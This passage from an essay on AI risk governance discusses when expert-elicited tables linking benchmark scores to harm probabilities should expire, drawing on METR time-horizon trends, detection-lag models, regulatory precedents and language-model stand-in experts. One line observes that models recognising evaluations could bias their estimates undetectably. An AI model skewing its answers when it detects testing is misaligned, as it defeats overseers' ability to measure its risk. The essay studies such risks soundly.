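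A re-elicitation trigger is an event, chosen in advance, after which the table's owner must ask the experts again. One trigger is a new kind of model, like the first reasoning models, which misled the judges of transcripts. Another is a serious incident that happens by a route the table omits. A change in defences should also count, because it alters how much harm a given capability leads to.

The remaining trigger is a failed prediction, which can show, before anyone comes to harm, that the experts misjudged the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the length of software tasks that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, up from about five. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated length of about 12 hours, and by March she judged her forecast much too conservative (Cotra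 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A mechanical rule might not have made the table expire, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Organisers can collect predictions about harm in the same way. In the ninth round, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Reported losses for 2025 were nearly $21 billion. A reported total for 2026 far outside the predicted range would be a reason to reopen any table about cybercrime, though it would not show which estimate was wrong.

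Triggers miss gradual change and events that nobody notices. Since each rule has different gaps, a table should expire under whichever applies first.

### How long until models reach the top row

If the length of the tasks that models can solve keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

useful life = doubling time × log₂(task length at the top score level ÷ longest task the best model can solve now)

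METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months.

A table whose top level is four times the current level is two doublings from its ceiling, so it lasts about seven months. SaferAI took eight weeks to elicit one scenario. If the experts start work on the day someone measures the best model, users can use the finished table for about five and a half months. The next round has to begin eight weeks before the table expires, three and a half months after publication.

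For the table to last a full year, the organisers would need a top level about 14 times the current one. The best public models METR has measured reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, and 14 times that is nearly ten weeks of full-time work. Few benchmarks contain tasks that long, and someone would usually have to guess how long they would take a person.

Finding experts for each renewal would be harder than paying for it. At SaferAI's $10,000 per scenario, renewing all nine of its risk models every seven months would cost roughly $150,000 a year, less than a tenth of the price of the biology laboratory trial. But most of the specialists SaferAI approached did not take part, and it would need people willing to repeat the exercise almost twice a year, unless language models can take over some of the work.

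The Cybench pilot offers a rough check on the formula. In March 2025 leading models could solve most tasks of up to about half an hour, and the table ended at 330 minutes, three and a half doublings away. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the table would have lasted about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have lasted about one year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after 11 months and, in Anthropic's corrected results, solved every task.

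The formula does worse from a later starting point. In late 2025, SaferAI judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve tasks that take about 45 minutes. Even at the faster rate, the formula gives another ten months from that point, but Opus 4.6 was released in February. Anthropic's grading errors may have made Sonnet 4.5 look weaker than it was, which would explain part of the formula's error. A cautious table owner could halve the formula's estimate.

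### How far to trust the doubling time

METR's figure describes tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The figure may suit hacking puzzles fairly well, since their answers are checkable, but models' ability to deceive an employee or run a long criminal campaign may improve at a different rate.

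Treating every doubling as equal also poses a statistical problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern as the current ones. A table with a top level of several hundred hours could therefore expire much earlier or later than the formula implies.

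In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked at errors in the human times. METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it often rests on a few attempts or an informed guess. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or about three weeks for a table with a seven-month useful life. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error affects the model's horizon but not the length of the table's top task, it changes the table's useful life by more than four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also alter the doubling time.

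The current level is least certain when the tests are nearly saturated. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current rate. With an interval that wide, a table's owner can't tell whether the table has a year left or has already expired.

The doubling time also changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models. A table's owner should use the most recent rate and recalculate the expiry date whenever that rate changes.

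### Where to set the capability limit

The limit has to leave time for the next elicitation. Eight weeks is about half a doubling, so the owner should start the next elicitation when models can solve tasks about 70% as long as the longest one. In the pilot, that is about 230 minutes. Waiting for a model to reach the next-to-last row, at 244 minutes, would leave just under seven weeks.

Models improve in jumps. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate for it is more than twice as high. A single release like that could take the best model from below the limit to beyond the table's top row, so the expiry rule also has to cover what happens if the table expires before its replacement is ready.

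Gaps in testing add a further delay. In the mathematical model of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, testers know only the most dangerous level a model has reached in any test so far. If their tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have noticed a model crossing the limit is

1 − e^(−*rx*)

where *x* is how far past the limit the model is and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. With distance in doublings and *r* equal to 1, testers have a 63% chance of noticing a model that is one doubling past the limit. On average they notice one doubling late. At the current rate that is 3.6 months, about twice as long as the elicitation itself.

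### A biology forecast that events overtook

Experts in biology and biosecurity have already seen a condition they thought was years away come true within months. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 of these experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. This is the written test whose scores later overstated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory.

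Most participants expected no model to match that team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025, a few months after the survey and before the study came out in July.

The study, used as a score-to-harm table, would have put the yearly risk at 1.5% from then on. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, in connection with the laboratory trial. The survey asked for the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028, this time also counting any that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's figure without the AI advance.

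The new panel may have been more optimistic. But the earlier experts thought a model that good at virology was at least five years away, so they probably also imagined that AI would have advanced quickly in many other ways by then. o3 met the condition early, without those other advances. Their 1.5% may therefore have been a reasonable answer to the question but the wrong figure for April 2025.

Three months after the first survey, the Institute told participants how the trial had turned out and asked 65 of them again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. This follow-up was a prompt response to new evidence, but it concerned the laboratory trial and did not repeat the question about matching the virologists, so it gives no direct replacement for the 1.5%.

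With a yearly expiry date, that figure would have stayed in use for months after o3 met the condition. If the table had instead been set to expire when a prediction failed, it would have expired at once, because the experts had also forecast when AI would reach each capability. Organisers of other elicitations could collect such forecasts with little extra effort.

The first study also shows why changes in defences belong among the triggers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% with strong protection against misuse of the models and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An estimate made before these measures could be about three times too high after them, even if no model's score changed.

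### Renewal rules in other fields

Regulators in older fields set longer intervals, partly because reactors and loan books change more slowly than AI models do.

| Subject | Longest interval | What brings a review forward |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards at US Department of Energy nuclear sites | 10 years | Significant new data or methods |
| Risk assessments for newer US reactors | 4 years between upgrades | Changes to the plant, through routine maintenance |
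| Models used by US banks (2011 guidance) | 1 year | Changes in products, customers or markets |
| EU banks' estimates of default risk | 1 year | New information |
| AI companies' safety frameworks under the EU Code of Practice | 1 year | Good reason to think the framework inadequate |
| Reports on their most capable models under the same code | 6 months | Serious incidents, changes to the model or its use, doubts about the tests |

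A yearly review would let METR's time horizon grow tenfold between reviews at the current rate. A six-monthly one would let it roughly triple.

The nuclear rules are more useful for deciding what counts as a renewal. American engineers distinguish between maintaining a risk assessment and upgrading it. Maintenance keeps the assessment in line with the plant, for instance after operators replace a pump or collect new failure data. An upgrade introduces a new method or changes the scope enough to affect the most important accident sequences, and independent engineers must review it. For a harm table, updating the count of ransomware gangs would be maintenance, while changing the benchmark or adding a pathway would be an upgrade, after which the experts should answer again.

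A review also need not lead to a new expert study. Reviewers at Department of Energy sites first ask whether new data or methods have made the old hazard assessment inadequate. The owner of a harm table could make a similar check by showing two or three of the original experts what has changed, and reconvene the whole panel only if they revise their answers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to the expiry rule a harm table needs. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its grounds for updating a report include developments that undermine the validity of the company's tests, which would cover saturation. But a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, even though people may have learned to use it more effectively.

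Anthropic reports on risk more often than the code requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the safety policy that the company adopted in February 2026 commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. Its October 2024 policy had combined a capability limit with a date, requiring a full reassessment once a model had used four times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) or once six months of improvements from later training and better tools had accumulated.

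### A sample expiry clause

Suppose a regulator wants a table for ransomware attacks on small firms. On 4 January 2027, when the experts begin work on it, the best model can solve hacking tasks that take a person 25 hours. The table's top score level is 100 hours, so under the formula it expires on about 10 August.

| Item | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named official at the regulator, with a named deputy |
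| Published | 1 March 2027 |
| Expiry date | 10 August 2027. The owner reconvenes the experts by 15 June. |
| Capability limit | The owner reconvenes them within a week if any model, released or not, solves 70-hour tasks more than nine times in ten. The table lapses when a model does the same with 100-hour tasks. |
| Triggers | A model that works in a way the experts did not consider; a serious attack by an unlisted route; a defence that most small firms have adopted since January; a result outside the experts' 90% range for any forecast they made alongside the table |
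| After a trigger | The owner publishes a notice within two weeks. The table lapses eight weeks after the event unless the experts have confirmed or replaced it. |
| After the table lapses | Nobody may use it to argue that a model's risk is below a limit. Users treat each figure as a minimum, unless the trigger was a better defence, in which case they stop using the affected figures. |
| Amendments | Any change to this clause applies only to the next table |

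The rule for lapsed tables matters most to a developer with a new model. If the last row gives a 58% chance of harm and the regulator's limit is 70%, the developer could cite the table in July, before it lapses, but would need other evidence in September. It might also have to add safeguards while it waits for the table to be renewed. This gives the developer a reason to help pay for the renewal.

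A clause that required users to assume the worst about every model once the table expires would be too harsh, because a small model that solves only 10-hour tasks does not become dangerous when a stronger one is released. The sample clause still leaves the small model's developer without a usable table for a while, so the table's owner could renew the lower rows first, or ask the experts only whether they still stand by their estimates in those rows.

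### What if the owner ignores the clause?

The table's owner can overlook a trigger, deny that it has fired, or rewrite it. An owner that is also the developer has the strongest reason to do so, because renewing the table might delay a release.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for judgment a trigger can leave. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself decides whether either of the threshold's two conditions holds. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the condition about dramatically faster AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the policy with METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which she took no part, and concluded that the company already appeared to have met that condition.

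Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

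A developer can also easily rewrite its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An earlier policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but the new one does not, because Anthropic thinks that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic explained the change openly and may be right about the incentives, but people who relied on the old commitment can no longer do so.

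The sample clause deals with inaction by making the table lapse unless someone renews it, and with rewriting by applying amendments only to the next table. Giving ownership of the table to a regulator removes the developer's conflict of interest, though a regulator may lack staff or want to avoid a dispute with a large company. The owner should also have to publish every decision that a trigger has not fired, with reasons. If some of the evidence is secret, the notice can follow METR's practice of stating which conclusions depend on it.

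Numerical limits leave less room for argument, but someone still has to measure whether a model has reached them. METR may skip a model, so the clause should name at least two testers and treat a frontier model that nobody has tested within a month as having reached the limit.

Some triggers, such as the arrival of "a new kind of model", can't be defined by a number and need judgement. For these, the expiry clause could let any two of the experts who filled in the table demand a renewal without the owner's consent. They know what they were picturing when they answered, so they are well placed to notice when a new model no longer fits it. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary elicitation, which is a much smaller problem than relying on a badly wrong probability for a serious harm.

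## Should the table be repaired or replaced?

The owner of a lapsed table can recalculate its entries, ask experts about a new benchmark, combine several kinds of evidence about a model, or stop tying the probabilities to benchmark scores.

Recalculating is the easiest option, and it works when only the background facts have changed. If new records show twice as many ransomware gangs as the experts were told about, the owner can scale up that factor and leave the others alone. This doesn't help with models beyond the top row, because the experts never gave estimates for them.

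A new benchmark can measure stronger models. Linking can show where the old rows fall on its scale, but experts still have to estimate the harm probabilities for the new rows. The table's owner also has to choose a suitable benchmark. In SaferAI's ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. Perhaps the experts found BountyBench's real software flaws more relevant than Cybench's puzzles, or perhaps the five BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. If relevance was the reason, a more realistic benchmark would improve the table more than a harder set of puzzles.

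### Asking experts for the total risk

Dropping benchmark scores would be a bigger change. Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety and had co-written an earlier risk-management framework with SaferAI researchers, suggested something close to this in a 2026 online discussion with the SaferAI team. He asked whether SaferAI's narrow questions gave better estimates than showing experts a new model, describing everything it can do, and asking how much damage it would cause in a year.

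Roger guessed that the direct question would do better. He thought, for example, that benchmark scores revealed little about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview. He would still have preferred the direct question if experts answering the narrow ones also got a full description of the model, because multiplying separate estimates leaves out how people react. More criminals will try an attack that pays well, and victims who lose a lot of money will improve their defences.

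Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose criminals carry out either 100 or 300 successful attacks a year, with equal probability, and each attack costs the victim either $1 million or $3 million, also with equal probability. If the two quantities are unrelated, the expected annual loss is $400 million. If profitable attacks attract more criminals, so that both quantities are high or both are low, the expected loss is $500 million. If costly attacks lead to better defences, so that one is high when the other is low, it is $300 million.

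The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on them more readily. A textbook on elicitation also cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions produced better estimates than a single overall question. The team admitted that these studies are old and might not apply to AI risk, and that combining the narrow answers might cancel any gain in accuracy.

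They also argued that a detailed risk model shows where the risk comes from. In SaferAI's ransomware model, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving from one machine to another. With late-2025 AI, they fail more often at moving between machines. A company could use that result to decide which defence to strengthen, but couldn't get it from a single damage figure.

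Roger didn't think experts' agreement on narrow questions was a reason to prefer those questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The SaferAI team answered that experts asked for a total may be picturing different attacks, whereas narrow questions get them to consider the same one. But the team granted that averaging over different interpretations might be useful, as it can be in forecasting, and said they hadn't tested this.

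By the end, the two sides were fairly close. The SaferAI team agreed that their models' biggest drawback was being static, and that they used too few benchmarks. The team wanted to use both methods and adjust the detailed model in light of the direct estimates, but lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Roger, who said he didn't know the field well, supported asking experts to explain their answers, with explicit models if they liked, and thought the narrow estimates were useful evidence for a broader judgment.

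Roger's case for giving experts a full description of the model is stronger than his case for asking them a direct question. Epoch AI found that newer benchmarks did show Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits. But a score leaves out a lot that experts could use, such as how long the model can work without help. SaferAI could give experts that information and still ask its narrow questions. But a description covers only one model, so experts would have to meet again for each new release.

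### How to compare the two methods

An experiment could test both of Roger's suggestions at once. Organisers would randomly assign experts to four groups:

| | Total damage | Narrow questions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Full description of the model | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would forecast figures that somebody will later publish, such as recorded ransomware attacks and insured losses in several countries over the next six months. The organisers would calculate totals from the narrow answers, then compare all the forecasts with what happened. They could also show Groups 2 and 4 the calculated totals and ask whether they agreed. If the experts' revised totals were more accurate, the organisers' formula would probably be wrong.

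Recruiting would be difficult, because filling four groups of nine would take about 170 invitations at the acceptance rate of SaferAI's ransomware study. Losses in different countries tend to rise and fall together, so ten countries would provide much less evidence than ten independent results. The experiment would also show little about which method is better for catastrophes.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the same trade-off. Some doubted that detailed models were worth the effort when the data were so poor, because the results can depend heavily on weakly supported assumptions. Participants increasingly agreed that the field would need several risk models. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree about which defence would reduce it most. That is enough to choose a defence, but not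 to show that an AI model's risk is below a legal limit.

### Using several benchmarks at once

An owner who keeps benchmark scores in the table can use more benchmarks. At present, each factor in SaferAI's risk models depends on one benchmark, so a misleading score affects the whole factor. But with three benchmarks and five score levels on each, a full table needs a row for each of the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert would have to make 1,250 judgments per round instead of 50. At the Cybench pilot's pace of 15 minutes per judgment, including discussion, this would take more than 300 hours.

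Many of the combinations would also be hard to imagine, such as a model that scores at the top of one hacking benchmark and at the bottom of another. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) notes that people without training in probability struggle to judge interactions among many conditions.

One shortcut engineers use for this problem is the "noisy OR", which assumes that each cause can produce an effect independently of the others. Experts estimate how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself, and a formula combines their estimates. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) uses this method to reduce the number of estimates from 54 to 10 in an example about diseased apple trees.

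The noisy OR is a poor fit for benchmarks, because a benchmark score doesn't cause a crime. Suppose we estimate a 30% chance of a successful attack from each of three hacking benchmarks alone. The noisy OR would combine these estimates into 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, as if the criminals had three separate ways to succeed. If the benchmarks all measure the same skill, the combined estimate should stay close to 30%.

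*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a method that doesn't assume independent causes. Experts give estimates only for combinations of conditions that fit together, and they assign each condition a weight. The number of estimates grows in proportion to the number of conditions. For three benchmarks with five levels each, experts would fill in at most 15 rows and choose three weights.

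A latent capability variable, θ, would reduce the work further. The experts would give a harm probability for each of five levels of this underlying skill. Analysts would use all the benchmark scores to estimate how likely the model is to be at each level, then average the experts' probabilities, weighted by those estimates, as they could for a perfect score.

Suppose the scores imply a 20% chance that a model is at level 3, a 50% chance of level 4 and a 30% chance of level 5. If the experts' harm probabilities for those levels are 40%, 50% and 65%, the combined probability is about 53%. Each expert is back to making 50 judgments for the ten factors, however many benchmarks the analysts use. When one benchmark saturates, the analysts can add another without asking the experts again, as long as the new model's skill is within the levels the experts considered.

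This method assumes that the scores are related to harm only through θ. That would be wrong if a model were unusually good at exploiting software but poor at deceiving employees. Analysts could use a separate variable for each skill, but the experts would then have to answer more questions. If eight of the ten factors depended on one skill and two depended on both, each expert would make 8 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 90 judgments. The experts would also need a concrete idea of each level, so the organisers could list tasks from several benchmarks that a model at that level can and can't do.

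### Language models as stand-in experts

Every option except recalculation needs more answers from experts, who are scarce and expensive. SaferAI therefore tried asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same estimates, using five personas of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because a single model played all five of them. Their uncertainty did not grow with AI capability as the humans' did, so a table updated this way could look too precise for the strongest models.

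Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly, using several language models. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They first checked the method on questions with known answers, asking panels of five personas to predict an AI agent's success rate on Cybench, CyberGym or BountyBench from the results of other agents. The panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

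When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels did badly, so they had been relying on knowledge of particular models. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than any the panel had seen. An owner would face the same situation when updating a table for a new frontier model. The panels' ranges were also too narrow to be reliable, containing the right answer in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

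They then repeated SaferAI's Cybench pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. Opus 4.1's estimates were about 13 points from Group A's, and generally higher, so the organisers' choice of language model matters a great deal. Using five personas on one model is also closer to consulting one expert than five. In the ransomware study, after the personas had seen a summary of one another's answers, those on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, but the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4.

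The main advantage of these panels is that organisers can question them again at any time. In the ransomware study, both panels' first estimates of ransom payments were far below the figure for attacks without AI. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. Most of the personas had multiplied the two numbers, although the question was only about the amount paid by victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level. In a separate study of melting ice sheets, the researchers added observations made after the original experts had answered, and GPT-5.1's estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

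Language models could therefore refresh a table after every major release, provided that human experts check some of the answers. The table's owner could run simulated expert panels on models from at least two developers and reconvene the human experts if the panels differ by more than a set amount. Correcting the language models' low estimates of quantities would be harder. If humans expected twice as many attackers as the models did last time, the owner could double the new figure, but that correction might not suit harder tasks, because the gap between human and simulated experts in SaferAI's study grew with task difficulty.

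Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement between panels doesn't prove accuracy either. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they are meant to measure. As models get better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also be less willing to act on a language model's estimate than on an equally accurate one from a human expert.

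### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. His paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might say the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But it could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could all be blank or all have stars.

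Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The 4/6 is Plausibility, or what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't happen. The gap between them is ignorance. An expert can express all this with three numbers that add up to 1: *C* for evidence that a catastrophe will happen, *N* for evidence that it won't, and *I* for ignorance. Then

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = 1 − *N*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

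Very different states of knowledge can lead to the same probability. Here are three that would produce the 58% in the last row of the Cybench pilot:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 58% | 79% |
| 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.90 | 58% | 96% |

A regulator might accept the first 58% as a basis for a rule but ask for more research before relying on the third. To distinguish such estimates, Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the event happening.

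The extra questions take little effort, and they would make experts' disagreements easier to understand. Combining the answers is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has independent evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, while another gives 4% for both. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

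The amount of ignorance is also a guess, because nobody can count the facts they don't know about AI the way they can count the unseen sides of a die. Lohn accepts that experts may be no more accurate with these numbers than with probabilities, and says the aim is mainly to think and communicate more clearly. He also notes that computer break-ins are common enough for ordinary statistics to work in many cases. His method is therefore more useful for rare catastrophes, or for the catch-all probability, than for ransomware.

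### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on small ones. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither kind of support, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider them just guesses.

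A good track record doesn't do much to support a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for far less likely events. They calculate that under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, because those affected are entitled to a justification they could reasonably accept.

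Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a harm table for an unprecedented catastrophe, especially if a regulator wants to use a small probability to ban a model. It is weaker against a table for ransomware, which has plenty of past cases. They themselves see a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. A reader of their essay replied that the same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They had already argued in the essay that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict others, but that is a political view and doesn't follow from the statistics.

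SaferAI gives similar advice for now. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they publish so that other experts can say which ones they think are wrong.

### What happened in nuclear safety after 1975

SaferAI's main precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. American regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident, but in 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required probabilities. One adviser asked whether they dared attempt the study before they really knew how to do it.

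Critics attacked the results, and the Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such failures. Engineers kept improving the method, and the Commission later adopted numerical safety goals, including less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

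This history supports SaferAI over Roger on one point. The study's most useful result was its ranking of the causes, which remained valuable even though people disputed the probabilities. Experts who estimated only the total risk could have been equally accurate without drawing attention to the minor failures.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nuclear engineers had a fixed design to study and some data on how often its parts failed. Those parts didn't respond to incentives, whereas attackers may change their behaviour when an attack becomes profitable. Roger similarly said that detailed modelling contributes much more to nuclear safety than to cybersecurity. Nuclear engineers also had decades to correct their mistakes, while a harm table may be out of date within months.

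Numerical predictions still have an advantage over verbal ones because they can turn out to be clearly wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, reviewers have an obvious reason to re-examine the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. But someone has to compare the predictions with real incidents, and SaferAI had not yet done this for its models when it published them.

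Checking uplift will also get harder. Incident databases often don't record whether attackers used AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect that as more criminals adopt it, researchers will have fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Total losses will remain easier to observe, which is another reason to collect forecasts of them alongside the table.
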